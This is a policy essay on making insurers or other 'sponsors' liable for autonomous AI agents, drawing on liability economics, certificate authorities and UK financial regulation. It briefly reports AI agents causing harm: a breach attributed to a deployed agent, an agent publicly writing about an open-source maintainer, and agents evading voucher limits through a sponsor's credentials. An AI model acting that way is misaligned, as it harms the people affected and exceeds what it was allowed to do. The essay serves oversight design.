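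AB 316 leaves a gap for sponsors. An insurer that only vouches for an agent hasn't developed or modified it, and arguably doesn't use it either, so the insurer might claim that the agent's independence relieves it of responsibility. The insurer can close the gap by promising to pay for the agent's orders even if they were mistakes, but a stranger who has no contract with the insurer would need a law that closes it.

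Many crimes require intent, which is as hard to prove here as it would be for Argentina's automated companies. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), explains that a prosecutor would have to prove what the company that deployed the agent intended or knew, even if nobody there ordered or foresaw what the agent did.

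A government review prompted by the Medicare breach suggested a way around this. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a possible "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if it was responsible for developing a model that did harm and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The government has agreed to consider such reforms but hasn't yet made them law. The offence is close to the carelessness rule for sponsors, except that it would apply to developers and carry criminal penalties. Both would require someone to decide which steps were reasonable.

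### Sponsors too poor to pay

None of these rules gives a sponsor with little to lose much reason to be careful. A "judgment-proof" party can't pay in full what a court orders it to pay. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such parties take too little care and too many risks, because they ignore the part of the harm they could never pay for.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm in a year, and its sponsor can reduce that chance to 0.2% by installing a $50,000 monitoring system. The expected harm (the chance multiplied by the loss) falls from $100,000 to $20,000. This $80,000 reduction is more than the system costs, so the system is worth installing.

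A sponsor with only $1 million at stake expects to lose $10,000 without the system (1% of $1 million) and $2,000 with it (0.2%). The system would save the sponsor $8,000 but cost it $50,000, so even an honest sponsor that judges the risk correctly would skip it. If the harm occurred, the victims would bear the other $9 million.

The smallest stake that makes the precaution worthwhile for the sponsor is the one at which the reduction in risk saves it exactly $50,000:

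(0.01 − 0.002) × stake = $50,000, so stake = $50,000 ÷ 0.008 = $6.25 million.

The stake needed to motivate a sponsor can be lower under the carelessness rule. If a court would consider the monitoring system part of reasonable care, a sponsor that installs it pays nothing when harm occurs anyway. Installing it therefore removes the whole 1% risk of having to pay, so a stake of $50,000 ÷ 0.01 = $5 million is enough. Shavell found that carelessness rules have this advantage in general. The advantage disappears if careless sponsors have to pay only for accidents that the precaution would have prevented, because the sponsor is then back to comparing $50,000 with 0.8% of its stake.

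These calculations assume that victims always find the sponsor. If they find it only half the time, the sponsor's expected savings fall by half, and the stake would have to be $12.5 million to justify the precaution. Even a rich sponsor that had to pay for the full $10 million harm would expect to save only $40,000, so it would skip the precaution. In this example, victims have to trace at least 62.5% of accidents before full compensation is enough to make the sponsor careful. This is another reason why Kwon's admission that the Medicare breach might have gone unnoticed matters. If agents often do harm that nobody traces, the law has to improve tracing or charge sponsors more than the harm done in the cases that are traced.

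### Bonds and insurance

A sponsor has more at stake if it must post a bond before vouching for an agent. The sponsor deposits money with a court, regulator or bank and loses it if the agent does harm. Victims know the money exists, and the sponsor can't spend it, hide it or move it abroad.

A bond large enough to work can cost more than the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose the sponsor borrows $6.25 million for the deposit at an interest rate three percentage points higher than the deposit earns. The bond then costs the sponsor a net $187,500 a year, but even without precautions, the agent's expected harm is only $100,000 a year. Bonds therefore suit smaller risks. At the same rate, a $40,000 bond for the ordering agent would cost $1,200 a year, which a large practice might accept.

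Insurance needs less idle money because the insurer spreads the risk over many customers, but a sponsor may not choose to buy it. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a $10 million policy would cost the sponsor $100,000 a year without the monitoring system, or $20,000 with it, plus $50,000 for the system itself. A sponsor with $1 million at stake expects to lose only $10,000 a year if it buys neither insurance nor monitoring, so it would rather stay uninsured. Shavell identified this weak incentive to insure as a second effect of being judgment-proof, and it is a reason to make insurance compulsory.

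Once the sponsor has to buy the policy, it can choose between paying $100,000 without a monitoring system and $70,000 with one. It will install the system only if the insurer can tell whether it has. If the insurer can't check, it has to charge every sponsor the same, and a sponsor that spent $50,000 on monitoring would get no reduction in its premium. The insurer therefore needs the right to inspect the system and read the agent's records, and should be able to cancel the policy if the sponsor turns the monitoring off.

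A new kind of risk is hard for insurers to assess. They can price car insurance because they have records of millions of accidents, but they may have only a few dozen serious agent incidents to study, caused by models that companies have since replaced. They might charge far too much or too little for years. Rules that require companies to report incidents, such as those planned in Australia, would inform victims and give insurers better data.

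The required sum also has to grow with the number of agents. Suppose a sponsor keeps $10 million for claims and vouches for 100 agents, each with an independent 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm in a year. The chance of at least one disaster is about 63%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. If there were two or more, the first claim would use up the fund. Faults that the agents share could also bring several claims at once, so the sponsor's insurer would need its own insurance from other companies.

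The insurer that sponsors the dental practice's agent already holds reserves, and the $40,000 limit keeps each claim small. The requirement to buy insurance or post a bond would matter more for other sponsors, such as the cooperative or one of the AI-run A-corps. A regulator could let them choose either one, as long as the wholesaler could see from the voucher where the money was held.

### Whether the sponsor's liability relieves the creator

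Nuclear law offers one precedent for shielding the companies that build a dangerous technology from liability. Under international treaties beginning with the Paris Convention of 1960, the operator of a nuclear plant is generally the only party liable to victims of an accident. The company that supplied a faulty valve normally owes them nothing. Victims know whom to sue, and suppliers don't all have to insure against the same disaster. A sponsor could similarly be the only party generally liable to people harmed by an agent. Programmers who couldn't be ruined by a single mistake might then be more willing to build useful tools.

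But nuclear operators are few, licensed and easy to find, and they have to carry insurance. If anyone could sponsor an agent, and sponsorship relieved the creator of liability, a developer with billions of dollars could escape liability by having a shell company vouch for a risky agent. Even with an honest sponsor, the programmer would have less reason to fix a fault that only the programmer could see.

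The sponsor could deal with this through its contract, by refusing to vouch for an agent until the programmer has tested it or by requiring the programmer to repay losses caused by bad code. Those terms work if the sponsor knows what to ask for and the programmer has the money to pay. They work less well against a large AI laboratory, which can tell a small insurer to accept its standard terms or find another model.

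Keeping both parties liable is safer for victims, but splitting the loss equally can leave both too careless. Suppose the sponsor and the creator each pay half of the $10 million harm, and only the sponsor can install the $50,000 monitoring system. The system would save the sponsor 0.8% of $5 million, or $40,000, so the sponsor doesn't install it, even though the sponsor could afford to pay for the entire harm. The sponsor has to bear at least 62.5% of the loss for the system to be worth buying. The same calculation applies to the creator when only the creator can take the precaution, such as correcting the agent's instructions.

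The sponsor should therefore pay the victim first, without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault, and then recover the money from whoever could have prevented the harm. The creator would stay liable to the victim for anything the sponsor failed to pay, but only for harm caused by the creator's own faults. Similarly, the EU directive lets a victim claim the whole loss from any company liable for it, leaves the companies to settle their shares afterwards, and bars them from using a contract to exclude their liability to the victim.

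Under this arrangement, the insurer would pay the wholesaler $100,000 for the damaged database and recover up to $15,000 from the programmer. It would bear at least $85,000 itself, so it would have a reason to ask about the programmer's finances and testing before signing a voucher. If someone asked it to sponsor an agent like MJ Rathbun but refused to identify whoever had set the agent up, the insurer would have nobody to recover from. It should turn the agent down or set its price on the assumption that it will bear every loss alone.

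## How sponsors fail and how to detect it

An insurer that turns down an agent like MJ Rathbun gives up a fee, and a less careful rival may collect it. There is no record yet of how often this happens with AI agents. But companies have vouched for websites since the 1990s and for financial salespeople since the 1980s, and economists have run an experiment on people who vouch for borrowers. These cases are the best available evidence of how sponsors behave when they are paid to vouch but have to spend money on checks.

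### Companies that vouch for websites

When a browser opens a bank's website, it looks for a certificate, a signed record that ties the site's name to a public key. A company called a certificate authority issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the name. Browser makers decide which authorities to trust, and in general any trusted authority can issue a certificate for any site in the world. A careless authority can therefore endanger a bank that has never dealt with it.

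In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found signs that the Google certificate had been used against about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, apparently to read people's e-mail. DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed the Google one and didn't tell the public. The fraud came to light in late August when Google's Chrome browser warned a user in Iran, which it could do because Google had built a list of its own sites' keys into it.

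Browser makers dropped DigiNotar within days, and it was bankrupt by the end of September. But the Dutch government relied on DigiNotar for online services, and persuaded Microsoft to delay doing so in the Netherlands by a week while the government found replacements. An insurer that discovered a stolen signing key would have the same reason to keep quiet as DigiNotar did, so a sponsor rule should penalise concealment more heavily than the break-in.

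Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, had let partner companies check applicants on its behalf. In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found certificates that the domain owners had never requested. Google concluded that Symantec had failed to properly supervise at least four outside companies that it allowed to have certificates issued, and that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt. Symantec replied that only 127 were wrong. The larger number is a more useful measure of a sponsor's carelessness because it covers certificates whose checks nobody could rely on. An insurer that let software vendors examine agents for it could end up in the same position.

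Symantec's size made it hard to remove. In early 2015, its certificates made up more than 30% of those in use, and a browser that rejected them all at once would have shown warnings on a large part of the web. Many users would have blamed the browser and switched to another. Google therefore phased the certificates out, and Chrome rejected the last of them in October 2018, 21 months after Ayer's report. By then, Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor.

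In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would reject certificates issued by another authority, Entrust, from November 2024 onwards, but would keep accepting older ones until they expired. There was no known attack, but Entrust had repeatedly broken the industry's rules and had been slow to revoke faulty certificates, partly because its customers wanted more time to replace them. Accepting the older certificates spared those customers a sudden disruption, but it also left the certificates in use for up to 398 days, the longest life the rules then allowed. The industry has since agreed to cut that limit to 47 days by 2029, which will make it easier to drop an authority.

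### Public logs of vouchers

Ayer found Symantec's errors in a public log. Google's engineers had started designing such logs after the DigiNotar break-in, and since 2018 Chrome has required all new certificates to be logged. The issuing authority sends each certificate to logs run by several organisations, and each log returns a signed time stamp. Chrome rejects a certificate without these stamps. A bank can search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested.

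A log is of little use if its operator can quietly delete an entry. To prevent this, the log's software calculates a fingerprint of each certificate, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until a single number remains. Changing any entry changes that number, which the operator signs and publishes. About 20 fingerprints are enough to prove that a log of a million certificates includes a particular one.

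Insurers could log their vouchers in the same way. If a thief issued vouchers with an insurer's stolen signing key, the insurer would see vouchers in the log that were missing from its own records. An auditor could add up everything an insurer had promised and compare the total with its reserves. To protect customers' privacy, the public entry could show only the sponsor, the limit, the dates and a cryptographic hash of the rest.

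A log is less useful for catching a voucher for a dangerous agent. Google knows which certificates it has requested for its own sites, so it can recognise a false one immediately. Nobody can recognise as easily that an insurer should have refused an agent, and the mistake may stay hidden until the agent does harm. A certificate confirms only who controls a name. Swindlers can get valid certificates for their own sites, and the authority doesn't normally compensate their victims. Certificate authorities are therefore useful evidence on forged vouchers, skipped checks and the removal of a sponsor, but not on whether a sponsor will supervise an agent after signing.

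### Firms that answer for financial representatives

British financial regulation provides better evidence on supervision. A business in the UK normally needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to sell financial products or advise on them. Since 1986, a business without authorisation has been able to do this work as the "appointed representative" of an authorised firm that accepts responsibility for it in writing. A dentist who arranges credit for patients might do this. The authorised firm, which UK law calls the "principal", acts as the sponsor. According to HM Treasury's *The Appointed Representatives Regime* (2026), about 34,000 representatives work under some 2,400 sponsoring firms.

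The FCA's *Improving the Appointed Representatives regime* (2021) found that sponsoring firms had on average 50% to 400% more complaints and supervisory cases than other authorised firms. The supervisory cases are counted per firm, so they partly reflect the extra business that representatives bring in. Complaints per £1 million of revenue, a fairer measure, were also generally higher at sponsoring firms, especially small ones. Sponsoring firms and their representatives accounted for 61% of the £1.1 billion in claims on the UK's financial compensation scheme between 2018 and mid-2019, though that percentage isn't adjusted for their market share.

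These figures can't prove that sponsorship causes misconduct, because firms that take on representatives may differ from others in other ways. But every sponsoring firm was licensed and legally responsible for its representatives' agreed business, and the FCA still found that many checked representatives too little before appointing them and supervised them too little afterwards.

The FCA's *Improving the Appointed Representatives regime through greater use of data* (2023) describes a sponsoring firm that took on a business shortly after one of that business's directors was jailed for fraud. In a sample from 2021, 38% of sponsoring firms checked criminal records only at appointment. Some firms, known as regulatory hosts, do little regulated business of their own and mainly let representatives use their permission. More than 70% of the hosts in the sample had at least one full-time employee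 overseeing every five representatives, but others had fewer.

Some representatives also got around the ban on managing investments by lending their staff to the sponsoring firm, which is allowed to manage them. An agent could similarly escape the limits in its voucher by working under its sponsor's credentials.

The collapse of the finance group Greensill in 2021 drew attention to sponsoring firms that are small compared with their representatives. One of the group's companies was a representative of Mirabella Advisers. The FCA estimates that the group's failure directly cost investors around £1 billion. The FCA worries that a sponsor smaller than its representative may depend on the representative's fees and hesitate to challenge it. It also worries that the sponsor may lack the staff to understand the representative's business and the money to compensate the representative's customers.

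#### The 2022 rules

The FCA's *Improvements to the Appointed Representatives regime* (2022) set out new rules that took effect on 8 December 2022. Sponsoring firms must now give 30 days' notice of an appointment, review each representative every year and reconsider their supervision if a representative's business grows quickly. Each firm's board must sign an annual assessment of how well the firm is doing as a sponsor. Firms must also report complaints and revenue separately for each representative. Previously, the FCA received one combined complaints figure per firm, so it couldn't see whether most of a firm's complaints concerned a single representative.

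The FCA also set up a department for representatives, and the department's work led sponsoring firms to drop more than 1,300 of them, some dormant, between July 2022 and August 2023. The FCA wants firms to drop representatives that do no regulated business, because being on the FCA's register can make their unregulated products look safe. A wholesaler might likewise put too much trust in an agent that has a voucher for gloves but is selling something else.

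In 2021 the FCA thought about 10% of sponsoring firms and representatives might leave the market. Since then, the number of sponsoring firms has fallen by a third, from about 3,600 to 2,400, while the number of representatives has fallen by 15%, from about 40,000 to 34,000. The average firm now answers for 14 representatives instead of 11. The rules may not be the only cause, but the change fits a general pattern in which stricter duties drive out small sponsors and leave each remaining sponsor with more agents.

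#### The Treasury's proposals

Any authorised firm can still take on representatives without showing that it knows how to supervise them. HM Treasury proposes that firms should need the FCA's permission before doing so, which the FCA could later restrict or withdraw. Existing sponsoring firms would receive the permission automatically. This would avoid disrupting thousands of businesses, but the firms behind the existing complaints would not have to pass the new entry test.

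The Treasury also wants to close a gap in the complaints system. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' disputes without a court case, can order a sponsoring firm to pay only if the firm is responsible for what its representative did. If the representative went beyond the agreed business, the customer may get nothing through the ombudsman. The proposal would let the ombudsman order the representative to pay in those cases, though the Treasury concedes that many representatives are small and might not be able to afford a large award.

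That solution wouldn't work for an AI agent, which has no money. Courts have been moving towards a stricter rule for sponsors. Financial Reporter's *The PII question nobody has answered* (2026) describes a 2024 Court of Appeal decision that a sponsoring firm could be liable even for conduct it had expressly forbidden. The article also reports that some firms' insurance had exclusions so broad that it was effectively useless. A regulator therefore has to read a sponsor's policy, not just confirm that it has one.

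The Treasury's consultation closed on 9 April 2026. A week later, the Treasury was still reviewing the responses, according to Buzzacott's *HM Treasury consultation launched as Appointed Representatives regime is under review* (2026).

The British system resembles a sponsor rule because the sponsoring firm accepts continuing responsibility for someone else's conduct, often for a fee. But representatives are people and businesses with reputations to protect, and they change slowly enough for an annual review to be useful, whereas an agent can get a new model overnight. One employee for every five agents would also cost far too much. At $60 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, that is $120,000 per employee, or $24,000 per agent. A sponsor of AI agents would have to supervise them mostly with software, which has the advantage of being able to check every order.

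### Choosing well or applying pressure

A sponsor might improve results by choosing better agents or by making its agents behave better. In most vouching systems, it is hard to tell which is happening. *Referrals* (Bryan, Karlan and Zinman, 2015) separated the two effects in an experiment with Opportunity Finance South Africa, a company that makes small loans to people with steady jobs.

Between February 2008 and July 2009, the lender gave 4,408 borrowers a card to pass to a friend who wanted a loan. With half the cards, the borrower would receive 100 rand (about $12) if the lender approved the friend's application. With the other half, the borrower would receive the same sum only if the friend repaid on time, which gave the borrower a reason to choose a reliable friend.

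Borrowers referred 430 friends, and the lender approved 245 of them. It then telephoned the borrowers whose friends had been approved and unexpectedly changed the reward terms for half of them. Some who had expected money for the approval alone were offered another 100 rand if the friend repaid, while some who had been waiting for repayment were told they could collect their money immediately. The referrers had already chosen their friends, so the change could affect only how hard they pressed those friends to repay.

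The table shows the percentage of loans that the lender eventually wrote off as unrecoverable.

| Promise when choosing a friend | No reward for repayment after the call | Reward for repayment after the call |
|---|---|---|
| Money if the lender approves the friend | 15.5% | 4.7% |
| Money if the friend repays | 18.8% | 9.2% |

Pressure reduced write-offs by about ten percentage points in both rows, as the drop from the left column to the right shows. Write-offs were slightly higher in the bottom row, where people had a reason to choose a reliable friend, but that difference could easily be chance.

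Combining all four groups, Bryan and colleagues estimate that the incentive to choose well raised write-offs by 4.0 points, with a standard error of 4.1. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 4 points to an increase of about 12. They found no benefit from the incentive, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful one.

People did seem to try to refer reliable borrowers. Those whose reward depended on repayment referred fewer relatives and more colleagues and fellow church members. The lender also approved about 55% of referred applicants, compared with 23% of walk-ins. But the higher approval rate may only mean that borrowers with good credit scores have friends with good credit scores, which the lender could already see. Borrowers apparently knew little about their friends' reliability that the lender's own checks had missed.

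A reward of 100 rand was only about 3% of the average loan, so people probably didn't get their friends to repay just by sharing the money with them. Bryan and colleagues attribute the effect to social pressure. They don't claim that the pressure left everyone better off, since it may have been excessive for some borrowers.

Social pressure won't carry over to software, because an agent has no friendship to lose, but the effect of giving the sponsor a continuing stake could carry over. A sponsor with a reason to care what happens after signing has more direct options than pestering a friend. If it has the necessary access, it can read the agent's logs, lower its spending limit or switch it off. A sponsor that can only e-mail the cooperative has less influence over the agent than a South African borrower had over a colleague.

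Choosing whom to vouch for might work better with software agents than it did with loans, because an insurer can test an agent on a thousand trial orders before vouching for it, and nobody can test a borrower that way. But if the wholesaler can see the same test results, the insurer's choice gives it no new information, just as the borrowers' choices gave the lender none.

If the insurer pays the cooperative $50 for every agent it brings in, the cooperative has the same incentive as the borrowers in the experiment whose reward depended only on approval. The insurer should therefore pay most of the commission after the agent has worked for several months without a claim.

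### Vouching for programmers

Open-source projects let strangers propose changes to their software, and AI tools have made it easy to send them large numbers of worthless proposals. In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, a founder of the software company HashiCorp, released a system called Vouch to deal with this. According to Willison (2026), in *Vouch*, people can't contribute to a project that uses the system until an existing contributor vouches for them by posting a comment or typing a command. Existing contributors can also "denounce" a bad contributor to block them. Each project decides whom to accept and on what grounds.

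Vouch stores its decisions in a simple list. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* explains that projects can combine their lists, so someone trusted by one project may not have to start again at the next. Sharing also spreads mistakes. If fifty projects rely on the same list, one careless approval lets a person into all of them, and an unfair denunciation could shut someone out just as widely.

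Requiring a sponsor could shut out talented programmers who don't know anybody. An unsigned summary of press coverage describes a partial solution, in which newcomers introduce themselves in a public post and someone with the right to change the project's code decides whether to vouch for them. This removes the need for an existing contact, but a busy volunteer still has to read each introduction, and a language model can write a convincing one.

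Vouch, like Brin's plan, relies on refusal to deal with anyone who has no voucher. It could have closed MJ Rathbun's proposal to matplotlib automatically, though it couldn't have stopped the agent from writing about the maintainer on its own blog. The two are less alike on responsibility. Vouch admits user accounts, whether or not an agent writes the code, and the person who vouches doesn't promise to pay for anything. The basic design leaves each project to decide whether to remove members who repeatedly vouch for bad contributors. Vouch is also too new to provide much evidence of how people use it.

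### What an auditor could measure

Suppose an auditor collects the following invented figures on three sponsors of ordering agents.

| | Harbour Mutual | Quickseal | Meridian Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | 4,000 | 60,000 | 900 |
| Applications refused | 12% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Usual examination before signing | 25 minutes | 20 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Faulty test agents accepted, out of 50 | 3 | 41 | 4 |
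| Claims per $1 million of orders | 5 | 19 | 4 |
| Share of fees from largest customer | 4% | 3% | 70% |

#### Careless sponsors

Quickseal appears to take the fee and skip the checks. Its refusal rate and 20-second examinations don't prove this, because its customers might all use the same reliable software and the automated tests could be thorough. Claims are better evidence, as long as the auditor divides them by the value of the orders. A raw count would make any large sponsor look bad, as the FCA's count of cases per firm did.

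Claims arrive only after the harm, however, so the most useful sign is how many faulty agents the sponsor accepts in a test. The auditor applies for vouchers under ordinary company names, using agents with known faults, such as ignoring a spending limit. Harbour Mutual accepted three out of 50. A sponsor that misses 20% of faulty agents would have less than a 1% chance of accepting so few. At $200 per test agent, the audit would cost $10,000 per sponsor. If the sponsor is an AI system, some of the faults should be mistakes that its model tends to make.

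The regulator could bar Quickseal from signing new vouchers until it has examined its existing agents properly. The FCA has used a similar remedy, getting firms to stop taking on representatives while they fix their supervision. Examining 60,000 agents at 25 minutes each would take 25,000 hours. At $60 an hour, that would cost $1.5 million, or only $25 per agent, but customers who want a new agent in the meantime would have to go elsewhere.

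#### Colluding sponsors

A sponsor may also knowingly vouch for a bad agent because the same people own both, or because another sponsor vouches for its agents in return. Certificate authorities have had a problem with hidden ownership. In 2016 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that the Chinese authority WoSign had secretly bought another authority, StartCom. WoSign had also put false dates on certificates to get around a deadline for dropping an outdated technique. Browser makers stopped trusting both companies.

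An auditor can look for sponsors that do an unusual amount of business with each other. If Quickseal covers 2% of all agents, it should cover about 2% of the agents belonging to companies connected with Meridian. If it covers 60% of them, and Meridian covers most of Quickseal's, the auditor should investigate. The pattern alone doesn't justify a penalty, because there may be an innocent reason for it, such as a group discount.

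A sudden increase in outstanding vouchers might expose a sponsor that plans to disappear with its customers' fees, even though its past claims won't. Suppose a sponsor has $10 million in reserves and usually has $30 million in vouchers outstanding. If the public log shows its outstanding vouchers rising to $200 million in a month, the regulator should stop it from issuing more until it has explained the increase. An honest sponsor that has just won a large customer would lose some business during the delay.

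Besides making sponsors disclose their owners, the rule could require them to send a random 5% of applications to an independent examiner. If each second examination costs $25, that adds an average of $1.25 per application. These checks would catch occasional favours only by luck, but they would soon expose a sponsor that regularly approved bad agents.

#### Dominant sponsors

Market share roughly indicates whether a regulator could remove a sponsor without too much disruption, but the time other sponsors would need to take over its agents is a more direct measure. If the largest sponsor covers 300,000 agents and its competitors can together examine an extra 5,000 a day, the last agent would wait 60 days for a new sponsor. A sponsor that knows this may expect the same patience that Symantec received.

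Limiting each sponsor to 150,000 agents would cut the wait to 30 days, but a good sponsor that reached the limit would have to turn customers away. A second sponsor could also examine each agent in advance and agree to take over if necessary. At $25 per agent, this would cost $7.5 million for all 300,000 agents, or $375,000 for only the 5% whose interruption would do the most damage.

Short-lived vouchers make it less disruptive to remove a sponsor. If every voucher lasts three months, the regulator can ban new ones from that sponsor, as Google did with Entrust, and the existing ones will expire within three months without any agent stopping unexpectedly. This works for a sponsor that is slow or careless, but if someone steals its signing key, the regulator would still have to cancel all its vouchers at once.

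Meridian has the opposite problem. It examines agents carefully and has few claims, but one customer pays 70% of its fees, so it can hardly afford to withdraw a voucher from that customer. A rule could limit any customer to 20% of a sponsor's fees, but it would have to apply only after a sponsor's first year or two. Every new sponsor starts with a single customer, so an immediate limit would protect established sponsors from competition.

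#### Sponsors that exclude newcomers

As sponsors get better at avoiding risk, new businesses may find it harder to get one. An auditor can measure this by applying for vouchers for two identical agents, one for an established company and one for a company registered last month. If the first gets a voucher 90% of the time and the second 30%, the difference must come from the companies. Part of it may be reasonable, because a new company may have less money to repay the insurer for a mistake. The auditor could test this by giving both companies the same capital.

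Sponsorship can also give access to people who would otherwise be left out. British representatives include many small businesses that might never have applied for their own authorisation, and more than half earn less than £100,000 a year from regulated work, according to the FCA. How far sponsorship widens access depends on whether sponsors can make money from small and unfamiliar customers.

If newcomers can't find a sponsor, the rule could create a starter voucher with a limit of $500, backed by a fund that all sponsors pay into. If 10,000 newcomers used one and 3% of them cost the fund the full amount, the loss would be $150,000, or $15 per newcomer. A newcomer that paid for its orders for six months would have a record to show an ordinary sponsor. The fund would have to limit each identified person or group of companies under common ownership to one voucher, because otherwise a swindler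 could register a thousand new companies and take $500,000.
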